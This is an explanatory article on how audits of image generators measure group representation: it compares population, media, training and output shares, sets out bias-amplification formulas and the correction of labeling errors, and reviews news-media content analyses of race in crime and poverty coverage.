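# Population, Media and Training-Data Shares in Audits of How Generative Models Represent Groups

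## The different shares and the questions they answer

Generative models produce new text, images or video from a written request called a prompt. A prompt such as "a photo of a nurse" leaves most things about the nurse open, so the model has to fill them in, including apparent sex, age and skin color. Researchers usually study how a model represents social groups by running an audit. They send the model the same prompt many times, sort the people in the results into groups, and compare each group's share with another number. Most of this work concerns image generators such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Imagen, and much of it is about gender and race in occupations.

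Whether a model shows too few women engineers depends on the baseline, the number an auditor compares its output with. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that about 10% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's pictures looked like women. That share is low compared with the American workforce, where women held 19.3% of architecture and engineering jobs in 2025, according to *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, a table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It is about right compared with electrical engineers alone, 10.1% of whom are women. These workforce figures are newer than the model, a mismatch that a careful audit would avoid. The share is also low compared with the model's own training images, since women made up 25% of the people in pictures with "engineer" in the caption,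 but it matches the 10% in the subset whose captions gave no hint of gender. Someone who thinks the model should show men and women equally often will consider it far too low.

### Five shares

Five shares come up again and again in this literature, though authors seldom use the same names for them.

| Share | Definition | Unit | Usual source | Question it answers as a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
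| Population share | The group's fraction of real people in a stated population and context | People, e.g. people in work | Census or labor survey | Does the output match the world? |
| Depicted share | The group's fraction of the people in a stated body of media, such as stock photos or search results | People in existing images | Content analysis: systematic counting under fixed coding rules | Does the output differ from the images people already see? |
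| Training share | The group's fraction of the people in a model's training data, overall or for one context | Image-caption pairs, or people within them | Count of the training set | Has the model changed its material? |
| Output share | The group's fraction of the people a model generates for stated prompts and settings | Generated images | Repeated prompting | (This is the share under audit.) |
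| Target share | The fraction that someone decides the outputs ought to have | Generated images | A decision | Does the output meet a chosen standard? |

"Context" here means the role, topic or prompt within which the auditor counts, and it needs more care than it usually gets. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' engineering group includes architects and drafters but excludes software developers (20.3% women), whom many employers call engineers. The same table lists "stationary engineers" with boiler operators (4.1% women), outside the engineering group. It gives no percentages for biomedical, environmental or petroleum engineers, each of which has fewer than 50,000 workers. The period covered also matters. The 2025 averages cover eleven months because a government shutdown stopped data collection in October, and the Bureau cautions that they are not strictly comparable with other years.

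An output share depends on the prompt as well as the model. Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 images for each occupation with each of four wordings, including "a photo of the face of" an engineer and an engineer "at work". In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models for 100 images of "a person who works as" each of 50 occupations. They also asked for plain ID-style portraits so that software could classify the faces more reliably. A share measured from these portraits may not hold for images of people in the same occupation on a building site.

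The most familiar comparison is with a population, and Mucher and colleagues use US census data for it. They also concede that there is "no standard benchmark for reality" and leave the institution using the audit to decide what an unbiased generator would look like. A publisher who plans to replace stock photographs with generated ones instead wants to know whether readers will see something different from before, so the depicted share is the right baseline. A generator's images of an occupation can be close to search results but far from the workforce. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, separate the two baselines by treating labor statistics, search-engine results and generated images as "three different views" of an occupation.

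Researchers speak of bias amplification when a model's output is more skewed than its training data. Similar language is also used for comparisons with other baselines, so a claim that a model amplifies bias is incomplete unless it names the baseline. For example, Naik and Nushi write that DALL-E 2 "accentuates" the under-representation of women in several jobs, but they compare its output with labor statistics, which don't show whether the output is more skewed than the training data.

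Targets differ from the other shares because nobody can discover them by counting. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed the audit literature and found that authors sometimes confuse bias, a measurable disparity, with fairness, which requires a norm. Equal shares and shares in proportion to a population are two such norms. A labor statistic that describes the workforce becomes a target once somebody decides that the pictures should match it. Researchers can also apply a norm without stating it. Seshadri and colleagues compare outputs with training data, but they measure the bias of each as its distance from an even split between men and women.

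### From captioned pictures to new ones

An image generator learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures. One public example is LAION-400M, which has 400 million image-text pairs from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Its builders kept pairs whose text seemed relevant to the image, then removed duplicates and low-quality entries (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*). The text is mostly alt text, the short description a web page provides for readers who cannot see the picture. Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from the 2.3 billion English pairs in LAION-5B, a larger related dataset.

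In the most common method, diffusion, the training program adds random noise to a picture and adjusts a neural network so that it gets better at removing the noise. A second network, the text encoder, turns the picture's caption into numbers that guide the first. Over billions of repetitions, the network comes to link visual features with words. If most of the pictures captioned with the word "engineer" show men, the network comes to link the word with men's faces, even though no one wrote a rule about engineers.

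To make an image, the system encodes the user's prompt, starts with pure noise, and removes the noise step by step until a picture remains. The starting noise is random, so the same prompt yields a different person each time. Auditors can learn almost nothing about an output share from a single picture, so they request hundreds. Some newer generators use flow matching, which follows a deterministic path from noise to picture, but according to Smith and colleagues the sequence of parts is the same.

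The population share is measured in the population itself, the depicted share in the media from which the collection draws, the training share in the image-text pairs that end up in the collection, and the output share in the images the model generates. Developers often use a text encoder that someone else has already trained on separate web data, so a count of the picture collection may miss part of the material that shaped how the model depicts engineers. For commercial models, outsiders may have no training data to count. Naik and Nushi noted that, as of 2023, researchers had no access to the exact training sets of DALL-E 2 and Imagen.

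### Why the shares come apart

The population, depicted and training shares would match, apart from chance, if photographs and captions were a random sample of life. They differ partly because of reporting bias, which is people's tendency to record what is notable, so that things appear more or less often in records than in life. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) gave the problem this name in a study of programs that gather general knowledge from text. In roughly a trillion words of web text, Gordon and Van Durme found "brown hair" 594,997 times and "red hair" 382,989 times. A program that estimated hair color from those counts would conclude that there are about two redheads for every three people with brown hair.

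Gordon and Van Durme argue that speakers leave out what a listener would already assume. People seldom say that a pencil is yellow, but they do say when it is blue. Speakers also talk more about whatever they value or find interesting, and the distortion varies by genre, so a sports page and a business paper over-report different things.

Caption writers have the same habit. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) reports that the photographs in a densely labeled set of 500 contain about 8 main objects on average, and that a caption mentions 2.7 of them. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) measures, for each object, the probability that a caption omits it when it is visible in the picture. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found such omissions in web alt text, in captions by paid annotators and in captions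 that language models write. They also found that a larger collection does not help, because the habit behind the omissions stays the same. They studied missing information about number, position, time and negation, so extending the result to social groups is an inference.

The captions that Seshadri and colleagues examined, however, provide direct evidence for groups. Captions stated the person's gender for 68% of training pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics. People write "female" before "mechanic" much as they write "blue" before "pencil", so searching captions for gender words gives a different estimate of the share of women than looking at the pictures.

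Selection starts before captioning, with who gets into the record at all. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a story from Douglas Lenat, founder of Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense. At one point Cyc concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people in its data from that time were famous. Photographs can be skewed in a similar way, since a company website is more likely to show the chief executive than the night cleaners. What appears online also depends on why people post it. One LAION caption begins "Portrait of smiling young female mechanic inspecting a CV joint", which reads like a stock-photo agency's description of a picture it is selling. Such a picture is evidence of demand for images of female mechanics, but very weak evidence of how many mechanics are women.

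Collection and filtering shift the mix again. A dataset with English captions favors whatever English-language sites show. Removing duplicates reduces the weight of pictures that many sites repeat. Developers also filter images with software that scores their visual appeal. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) describes these scorers as widely deployed in preparing training data, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had extra training on a subset of higher-quality images. It is hard to tell from the outside whether such a filter favors particular groups, and the same paper reports that simple tests with synthetic images get both the direction and the size of the effect wrong. The mix can also change over time, because LAION distributes web addresses rather than the pictures themselves. Girrbach and colleagues could recover only about nine in ten of the pictures when they collected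 their copy in 2022.

### A group in a context, a trait in a group

Audits report a group's share within a context, such as the share of engineers who are women. They also report a trait's share within a group, such as the share of disabled people who use wheelchairs. The denominator is engineers in the first example and disabled people in the second. For the first, the prompt names the job but doesn't specify gender. For the second, the prompt names the group, and the auditor counts how often the output shows a wheelchair user.

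The wheelchair results are among the most lopsided in this field. In *Disability Representations* (2024), at least 98% of the pictures of "a disabled man" from each of four generators showed a wheelchair. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) reports wheelchairs in nearly 100% of pictures of "a person with a disability". In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) tested 17 models with almost 120,000 images and found that wheelchairs predominated in every model when the prompt specified disability in general or impaired mobility. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) summarizes earlier studies that also found disproportionate numbers of elderly and sad-looking people.

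A population baseline for wheelchair use among depicted disabled people has to come from disabled people, not the general public. Lichtenberg and colleagues cite estimates that 28.7% of US adults have a disability and 12.2% have a mobility impairment. By those figures, roughly 43% of disabled adults have a mobility impairment, and only some of them use wheelchairs. The share of disabled people shown in wheelchairs is also separate from the share of disabled people among everyone depicted, and correcting one does not correct the other. A generator could include disabled people in 16% of its pictures of "a person", matching the global estimate, and still show all of them in wheelchairs.

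Lichtenberg and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory from research on stereotypes, which holds that people give too much weight to the features that best distinguish a group from everyone else. This closely resembles reporting bias. Another difficulty is that many disabilities do not show in a photograph. The benchmark leaves out cognitive and intellectual disabilities for that reason, although cognitive impairments are the most common kind among US adults. In a stock library or a training set, a wheelchair may be the only reason an observer counts someone as disabled. Wheelchair use then helps to define the group, so its share within the group is high whatever the photographers did.

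### Perceived and self-reported labels

The same difficulty affects race and gender less visibly. A labor survey asks people about themselves, or asks one member of a household about the others. Naik and Nushi point out that the people in generated images do not exist, so an annotator can record only perceived attributes. Training photographs mostly show real people, but web pages rarely include how those people describe their own race or gender, so researchers label them from appearance too.

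Such labels were more reliable for gender than for race and ethnicity when Girrbach and colleagues compared their classifier's labels for 648 LAION-400M images with those of two people. The classifier never labeled someone female whom the humans had labeled male, or the reverse, though it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing where the humans chose "unclear". For race and ethnicity, the two humans had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 with each other and an average of 0.64 with the classifier, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A better classifier would not settle these cases, because the humans themselves disagree on the answer. Girrbach and colleagues add that the person in the photograph might not identify with any of their seven categories.

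An audit and the survey it is compared with may categorize people differently. Mucher and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assign each face exactly one label from White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino and Other. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table counts Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so 74.7% of US maids and housekeeping cleaners are White and 49.8% are Hispanic, with many people in both groups. Single labels cannot reproduce both figures, so an auditor has to convert the survey data into exclusive categories before comparing the two.

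Comparing outputs with training images avoids part of this problem, since the same software can label both. Seshadri and colleagues did this, but excluded every face for which the software's confidence in a binary gender label was below 90%. Both of their shares therefore describe only people whose gender the software classified with high confidence. The comparison is fair as long as the software makes the same kinds of error on generated faces as on photographs, which an audit can test by having people label a sample of each.

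## How gaps between shares are calculated and misread

A gap between two shares is one share minus the other, measured in percentage points. If women are 8% of the pilots that a generator produces and 10% of real pilots, the gap is −2 points. Errors usually come from the choice of shares or the quality of the labels used to calculate them, and seldom from the arithmetic.

### Splitting a gap into steps

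An auditor who knows all four measured shares can split the gap between output and population into steps:

output − population = (depicted − population) + (training − depicted) + (output − training)

The depicted and training shares each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and the steps always add up to the total. This identity holds by arithmetic and does not show that each share causes the next. A collection such as LAION draws on shops, news sites, stock agencies and blogs, so it is not a sample of any one medium. If the depicted share comes from stock photos, the step from depicted to training share may only reflect how stock photos differ from the rest of the web. The identity also does not predict what would happen if a developer changed the data. Raising women's share of the training images by five points might raise their share of the output by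 five points or not at all.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, use a shorter version of this identity. They define the bias of the training data as its share minus an "ideal" share, and the bias of the generated images as their share minus the same ideal. Subtracting one bias from the other cancels the ideal, so the change from data to output doesn't depend on what the share ought to be. They then take the absolute value, which keeps the size of the change but discards its direction. The longer identity must keep the signs for its steps to add up.

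The identity also requires the same group, context and labelling throughout. Suppose human coders find 18% women in a set of stock photos and software finds 21% in the same set. If an auditor uses 18 in one bracket and 21 in the next, the sum will be off by three points. Mismatched contexts are harder to notice because the sum still comes out right. Gupta and Brown (2026) encountered this problem in *Newer Is Not Fairer* with the prompt "cleaner". American labor statistics separate janitors, about 29% women, from maids and housekeepers, about 89% women. They used a weighted average of 46% and warned that the right figure depends on which job the word brings to mind. A generator that made 29% of its cleaners women would match the figure for janitors but be 60 points too low for maids and housekeepers.

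### A worked example: women among pilots

The shares in this table are invented, but the population share is close to the 9% that Gupta and Brown take from American statistics for 2023.

| | Counting all captions | Counting only captions that do not state gender |
|---|---|---|
| Population share | 10% | 10% |
| Depicted share (stock photos) | 18% | 18% |
| Training share | 24% | 9% |
| Output share | 8% | 8% |
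| Depicted − population | +8 | +8 |
| Training − depicted | +6 | −9 |
| Output − training | −16 | −1 |
| **Output − population** | **−2** | **−2** |

In the column for all captions, an auditor who has only the labor statistics finds a gap of 2 points and may well report that the generator shows pilots roughly as they are. With 100 generated images, the margin of error on a share of 8% is about 5 points either way, so the auditor could not distinguish this gap from zero. Yet women are almost a quarter of the pilots in the training images and fewer than one in twelve of those in the output. Stock photos and the training collection both raise the share of women above its level in the profession, and the model's output then lowers it by about as much as those two increases combined.

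The choice of medium changes only the first two steps. If the auditor used news photos, with 12% women, the steps would be +2, +12 and −16. The total would stay the same because the depicted share cancels, and the step from data to output doesn't use that share. An auditor who only wants to compare the output with the training data can leave out the depicted share.

The choice of captions matters much more. The prompt "a photo of a pilot" does not state a gender. Suppose that half the training captions do, with words such as "female pilot" or "airman", and that women are 39% of the pilots in those pictures. In the other half they are 9%, which gives the average of 24% used above. If the auditor compares the prompt only with captions that also don't state a gender, the training share is 9% and the steps become +8, −9 and −1. The auditor would then blame the data instead of the model, although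 neither has changed.

In real captions that stated an engineer's gender, Seshadri and colleagues found that 40% of the engineers were women, four times the share for the other captions. They compare this effect to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data shrinks or reverses within subgroups.

Which column to use depends on the question. To study why the word "pilot" alone produces men, the relevant captions are those that use it without a qualifier, although the other captions also shaped the network. The share of female pilots in the whole collection is 24%. The −9 in the second column combines a 6-point rise for the collection as a whole with a 15-point fall from setting half the captions aside, so it does not mean that women were lost between the stock photos and the collection. The women whose captions were set aside are still in the collection under "female pilot", and a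 user who types those words may well get images of women.

### The usual amplification formula

Studies of image generators often measure bias amplification with a single score for each occupation:

amplification = |output share − 50| − |training share − 50|

The vertical bars drop the sign, so each term is a distance from an even split. A positive score means the output is more lopsided than the data. For the pilots, the score is 16 (42 − 26) using all captions and 1 (42 − 41) using only captions without gender.

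Seshadri and colleagues, who use this formula, credit the approach to *Men Also Like Shopping* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), which studied image recognition rather than image generation. Zhao and colleagues trained software to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. For each activity, they took the group with more than its even share in the training pictures, which for two groups means more than half, and subtracted that share from the group's share in the software's answers. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training pictures and 84% of the cooks the software reported in new ones, an amplification of 17 points. The average over all activities was 5 points.

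Image recognition has a right answer because the photograph shows an actual person. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) point out that software that labeled every picture correctly would show no amplification. They also traced much of the amplification in one of Zhao and colleagues' two experiments to miscalibrated software, which answered "man" for 75.6% of people when the true figure was 71.2%. After they moved the cut-off so that the proportions matched, amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. When a generator is asked for "a pilot", there is no correct gender, so a score borrowed from recognition can't mean the same thing.

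The 50 in the formula is an unstated target. As long as both shares lie on the same side of 50, it doesn't affect the size of the score. The 16 for pilots, for example, is 24 minus 8. But the 50 determines which direction counts as worse, and readers can't tell this from the score alone. If the output share of women rose from 24% to 40%, the score would be −16, a reduction in bias. If it fell to 10%, the share in the profession, the score would be +14, an increase in bias. An auditor who wanted pictures to match the workforce would judge both changes the other way round.

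The formula also fails when the majority changes. Suppose women are 30% of the people in the training images for some job and 70% in the output. Both shares are 20 points from 50, so the score is zero, even though women's share has risen by 40 points. Seshadri and colleagues leave out occupations that switch sides, which avoids the misleading zero but may also discard some of the biggest changes. The original measure does not have this fault, because it tracks the share of the group that had the majority in training. Men fall from 70% to 30%, so the score is −40. A reader could still easily mistake that score for a great improvement, although the output is as lopsided as the training data.

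### Directional measures

Wang and Russakovsky replaced the 50% cut-off with the group's base rate, meaning its share of everyone in the training data. If a group appears in a context more often than its base rate would predict, a further rise counts as amplification, and if it appears less often, a further fall does. The final score is the average over all groups and contexts. In the example of the switched majority, with a base rate of 40% women, the score is −40, so the change now shows up in the result.

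A set of photographs with about two and a half times as many men as women illustrates why the base rate matters. Men are 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the older 50% rule associates ovens with men. But men are about 71% of the people in the whole set, so they appear with ovens less often than expected, and ovens are actually associated with women. The trained model associated ovens with women even more strongly, yet under the older rule this counted as a *reduction* in bias of 0.10.

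However, the base rate is also a baseline, and changing it can reverse the result. Suppose women's share of pilots falls from 24% to 8%. If women are 40% of all the people in the training data, 24% is a low share, and the fall scores +16. If they are only 20%, 24% is a high share, and the same fall scores −16. Auditors who use this measure should publish the base rate with it.

"Directional" refers to whether the context influences the group or the group influences the context, not to the plus or minus sign. Zhao and colleagues had found that men's share of the people the software reported with keyboards rose from 70% to 83%. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two influences and found that the software reported keyboards too rarely in pictures of men. The rise came from its guesses about gender, which were "man" for 78% of the people in keyboard pictures. For a generator, the equivalent distinction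 is between prompts that name a job but not a gender and prompts that name a gender but not a job.

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) point out in *DPA* that this measure also has a flaw, because it gives zero whenever the training data are balanced. Suppose women are half of the people in training, both overall and in the context, and 10% in the output. Neither group starts above its base rate, so the rule gives both changes the same sign, and a fall of 40 points for women cancels a rise of 40 for men. The simple formula with the 50s would give 40. This is a serious fault for anyone checking whether balancing a dataset worked.

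Tokas and colleagues measure predictability instead. They train a second program to guess the group from the context, or the context from the group, once with the labels in the data and once with the model's answers. The score is the difference between how well it guesses in the two cases, divided by the sum, and runs from −1 to 1. Dividing by the sum gives much more weight to new bias than to an equal increase in data that were already heavily skewed. But this score also does not seem to detect a switched majority. If pilots go from 70% men to 70% women, a program that always guesses the majority is right 70% of the time in both cases, so the score is zero. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) extends directional measurement to software that writes captions.

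All these measures were designed for software that labels or describes existing pictures. When an audit of a generator covers two groups in one context, it can avoid every fault described so far by reporting the signed difference between the output share and the training share, along with both shares.

### Several groups and several contexts

When there are more than two groups, auditors often combine the gaps into a single number called the total variation distance. They take the difference between the output share and the baseline share for every group, drop the signs, add up the results and divide by two. If the baseline is 50% for group A, 30% for B and 20% for C, and a generator produces 70%, 20% and 10%, the differences are 20, 10 and 10 points. These add up to 40, and half of that is 20 points, or 0.20. Auditors halve the sum because it counts each misplaced image twice, once as an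 extra in one group and once as a shortfall in another. A distance of 0.20 means that 20 of every 100 images would have to show someone from a different group for the shares to match. The distance ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when no group appears in both the output and the baseline.

The distance does not show which group is overrepresented. A second generator with 30% A, 50% B and 20% C also scores 0.20, but it shows too few people from group A, while the first shows too many. Mucher and colleagues report average distances from US census figures of 0.310 for one generator and 0.312 for another, yet the second underrepresented Black people more severely.

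Category choices and sample size affect comparisons between audits. Merging categories can lower the distance but never raise it. If a generator shifts 10 percentage points from group B to group C, an audit that counts both as "other" will not detect the change. Small samples push the distance up because it uses absolute differences, so chance differences in opposite directions do not cancel. In samples of 100 images, a generator that produces two groups equally often will have an average distance of about 0.04 from an equal split.

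Averaging signed gaps can hide errors that run in opposite directions. Suppose women are 70% of teachers and 40% of lawyers, and a generator shows 90% and 20%. The gaps are +20 and −20 percentage points, so their average is zero. Pooling equal numbers of images from the two jobs also hides the errors, because women make up 55% of the pooled images, which matches the average of their actual shares. The average size of the gaps, ignoring signs, is 20 points. Wang and Russakovsky found similar canceling in a language model. Measured against labor statistics, its bias was stronger than the baseline in some occupations and weaker in others, and these differences roughly offset each other. They recommend reporting each pair of group and context separately.

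### Gaps that come from labeling

Every count of generated people depends on a person or program assigning them to groups. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 generated pilots, 100 would look like women to a careful human viewer and 900 would look like men. An auditor's software labels 90% of the women as women (its sensitivity) and 90% of the men as men (its specificity). It therefore labels 90 of the 100 women correctly and 90 of the 900 men as women, so the auditor counts 180 women, or 18%, when the true share is 10%.

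If a labor survey in which people report their own sex also gives 10%, the generator matches the profession exactly, and the audit shows women overrepresented by 8 points solely because of labeling. Labeling could also explain the entire difference between the population share and the depicted share in the pilot example.

The general rule is short, and Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, give it with its reverse, which recovers the true share. With all quantities as fractions of 1:

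counted share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

true share = (counted share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the second line gives 0.08 ÷ 0.80, or 10%. Teo and colleagues tested the correction on generated faces that people had labeled by hand. In Stable Diffusion's pictures of "an individual", 18.6% were women. Software that was right for 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men estimated 20.3%, and the correction brought this to 18.7%. Among faces from another generator, 64.2% were women. Weaker software, right for about 80% of women and 92% of men, estimated 53.2%, and the correction brought this to 63.6%. Such errors usually pull lopsided shares toward the middle, and the smaller a group is, the more they inflate its share relative to its true size.

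The correction needs error rates that apply to the images being audited, and these rates vary widely. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, generated faces of men and women with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and ran them through several face-analysis programs. DeepFace's label matched the gender in the prompt for 99.6% of the men but only 51.1% of the women, while FairFace's matched for 98.9% and 96.8%. At those rates, if half the faces in a set were women, DeepFace would label 26% of the set as women and FairFace 49%. On images from two newer generators, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that DeepFace labeled gender correctly 93% of the time and FairFace over 99%. Both tests treat the gender in the prompt as correct, so if the prompt asks for a woman and the generator draws someone who looks like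 a man, the mismatch counts as the labeler's error.

This matters for Gupta and Brown, who used DeepFace to classify images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, including 2.1, and found that 76.4% showed men. They argue that only an implausibly large and one-sided error could produce such a figure from an even split, but the error rates that Doh and colleagues measured would turn an even split into 74% men. Gupta and Brown also checked DeepFace by hand. One of them looked at 50 of the images and disagreed with it on two, whereas those error rates would produce about eleven disagreements. The check is small, but it is better evidence against this explanation than their argument from plausibility.

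Labeling errors cannot move the measured shares further from the true ones, in total variation distance, than the fraction of people who are mislabeled. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports distances for race between 0.23 and 0.81 in eight models, using FairFace, and argues that mislabeling could not plausibly account for them. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering* puts FairFace's accuracy on race at 95% to 96%, and errors at that rate could shift the distance by no more than about 0.05. The argument holds even for the smallest reported distance, unless faces from prompts that leave race open are much harder to label than faces from prompts that name it. Faces from open prompts may well be harder to label. Mucher and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.463 between two people and their software on the Hispanic category, and they warn that this limits the accuracy of their distances.

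When the same software labels training images and outputs with the same error rates on both, the measured gap in the share of women has the same sign as the true gap but is smaller. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, a true fall of 20 percentage points is measured as 16. Sometimes the measured share shows that an assumed error rate is wrong. Software with 90% specificity should label about 10% of even an all-male set as women, so a share of 8% in a large sample means its specificity on those images is higher than 90%.

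Some traits also lie on a spectrum, so the labeler has to draw a line somewhere. If many faces sit close to that line, a slight change in how faces look can change the label for many of them. Zhang and colleagues used one classifier for both training photographs and generated faces, and found that shares differed between the two sets by an average of 3.25 points for traits such as "young" or "smiling", where many faces are close to the line, and 0.71 points for traits such as "eyeglasses" or "male", where few are.

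Even a perfect labeler would measure something different from a survey in which people report their own gender. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) argues that labels based on appearance may be a valid measure of perceived gender, but not of gender identity. The correction can recover the labels human viewers would give the pictures, but not self-reported gender.

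### When one share stands in for another

Wang and Russakovsky show that measured bias amplification depends heavily on the baseline. They had a language model fill in the pronoun for a worker in a given occupation, then scored the same answers against four baselines. Amplification was 0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", 0.091 against an even split that included "they", and 0.037 against the English Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data. Against American labor statistics it was −0.125, which means the answers reduced bias relative to that baseline.

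In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) therefore urge caution with the word "amplification". Gupta and Brown, for instance, use it for the difference between a group's share of model output and its share in labor statistics. The table lists the most likely substitutions. Unless otherwise noted, the figures come from the pilot example with all captions counted.

| Share the question calls for | Share used instead | False conclusion | What the right share gives |
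|---|---|---|---|
| Training share | Population share | The model stayed within 2 points of its data | It fell 16 points below them |
| Training share | Depicted share | The model lowered the share of women by 10 points | It lowered it by 16 |
| Training share in captions that resemble the prompt | Training share in all captions | The model removed most of the women | The output is 1 point below the matching captions |
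| Population share | Depicted share | The generator shows 10 points fewer women than the profession has | It shows 2 points fewer |
| Population share | Training share | The generator is 16 points away from reality | It is 2 points away |
| Depicted share | Population share | Readers will hardly notice if generated pictures replace stock photos | They will see 10 points fewer women |
| Population share | An even split | The generator misstates the profession by 42 points | It misstates it by 2; the 42 is the distance from a target |
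| Target share | Population share | The pictures are fair because they nearly match the workforce | No measurement can settle this; someone has to choose the target |
| Population share of the job in the pictures | Population share of a neighboring or broader job | A generator with 29% women among its janitors shows 17 points too few, judged by the 46% for all cleaners | It matches the figure for janitors |
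| Output share as viewers would label it | Output share from uncorrected software labels | A generator with 10% women overrepresents them by 8 points | It matches the population share |

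## Media images compared with populations, and their effect on viewers

Researchers use content analysis to measure a depicted share, such as the 18% of pilots who are women in the invented stock photos. They choose a body of media and a period, take all of it or a random sample, and write rules for what counts as, for example, a poor person or a police officer. Coders apply the rules, and at least two code some of the same material separately so the researchers can report how well they agree. The method is much older than image generators, and some of its clearest examples concern race in American news.

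### Three comparisons in crime news

Dixon and Linz (2000), in *Overrepresentation and Underrepresentation of African Americans and Latinos as Lawbreakers*, studied local television news in Los Angeles and Orange counties. They drew time slots at random over 20 weeks from October 1995 to June 1996, which gave them 116 usable programs. After about 30 hours of training, ten students coded the apparent race of police officers and of "perpetrators", meaning anyone the news described as sought, arrested or convicted. The students used video, mug shots, sketches and photographs where they could, and otherwise inferred race from a surname, a relative on screen or earlier coverage. Dixon and Linz removed stories about O. J. Simpson because they wanted to describe typical coverage, and kept only local crimes of the kinds that state crime reports track.

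| | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrators on television news (number) | 69 | 55 | 40 |
| Police officers on television news (number) | 18 | 13 | 93 |
| Share of perpetrators on television news | 37% | 29% | 21% |
| Share of people arrested | 21% | 47% | 28% |
| Share of police officers on television news | 14% | 10% | 69% |
| Share of police officers employed | 11% | 25% | 59% |

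In these counts, the news showed 1.7 Black perpetrators and 1.4 Latino perpetrators for every White one. It showed 3.8 Black perpetrators for every Black officer and 4.2 Latino perpetrators for every Latino officer, but fewer than one White perpetrator for every two White officers. Black people's share of perpetrators on the news was 16 percentage points higher than their share of arrests, while Latino people's share was 18 points lower.

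For Latino people, the comparisons give opposite results. Judged by the broadcasts alone, the news linked them with crime, but they were heavily under-represented as perpetrators relative to arrests. Dixon and Linz treat the first two comparisons as measures of what viewers might learn from the news, since viewers see the broadcasts and not the arrest tables. Only the third comparison helps show whether the news is accurate.

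The third comparison takes its "reality" from arrest records, which depend on where police patrol and whom they stop, and which omit the many offenses that never lead to an arrest. Dixon and Linz concede that arrest rates may partly result from racial discrimination. They used the rates because they had no other official figures on perpetrators' race, because viewers probably do not distinguish suspects from people under arrest, and because officials base policy on arrest rates. If police arrested Black people more readily than others for the same conduct, the Black share of offenders would be below 21%, and the news would have exaggerated it by more than 16 points.

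Unlike the arrest figures, the broadcast count can include people whom police are still looking for, and it can count the same person more than once. Dixon and Linz tested whether either of these varied by race and found no significant difference.

Dixon and a co-author later found a gap in the other direction in a sample of 146 episodes of national network and cable news from 2008 to 2012, according to the University of Illinois' *Muslims and Latinos much more prominent in TV crime news*. Black people were 19% of the violent perpetrators in the news but 39% of those arrested for violent crime, and 22% of the homicide victims in the news but 48% of those in crime reports. Dixon suggested that national news had turned from domestic crime to terrorism and immigration after 2001. However, this study also differs from the earlier one in region, type of outlet and type of crime, so the reversal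 can't be attributed to time alone. A claim that television news over-represents Black offenders is therefore incomplete without the outlets and years it covers.

The same study uses one well-matched baseline and one poorly matched one. Muslims were 81% of the domestic terrorists in the news and 6% of the domestic terrorism suspects in FBI reports, so both figures describe people in the same role. Latinos were 97% of the immigrants whom the news described as accused of a crime, but the study compares this with their share of all immigrants, 47%. The right baseline would be their share of immigrants accused of crimes.

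### Poor people in newsmagazines

Gilens (1996), in *Race and Poverty in America*, examined all 182 stories on poverty in *Time*, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News and World Report* from 1988 to 1992. He found them through index headings such as "poor" and "public welfare" and left out headings about Black Americans, which would have raised the count. The pictures showed 635 poor people. Coders could determine race for 560 of them, and 345 of those, or 62%, were Black, compared with 29% of poor Americans. A second coder checked a quarter of the pictures, with a reliability of 0.97. Even if none of the people whose race was unclear were Black, the share would still be 54%. In a random sample of 50 television news stories on poverty from the same years, the Black share was 65%.

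Gilens also compared the age and employment of the poor people shown in the magazines with those of the American poor. People over 64 were 11% of the American poor but only 2% of the poor people shown, which was 13 people instead of the proportional count of about 70. Among the working-age poor, 51% had jobs, compared with 15% of those shown. This employment gap was larger for Black people (42% against 12%) than for others (54% against 27%).

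The share of people who were Black also varied by topic. All 36 people in stories about the "underclass" were Black, as were 40% of those in stories about employment programs and one of the six people (17%) in stories about Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes.

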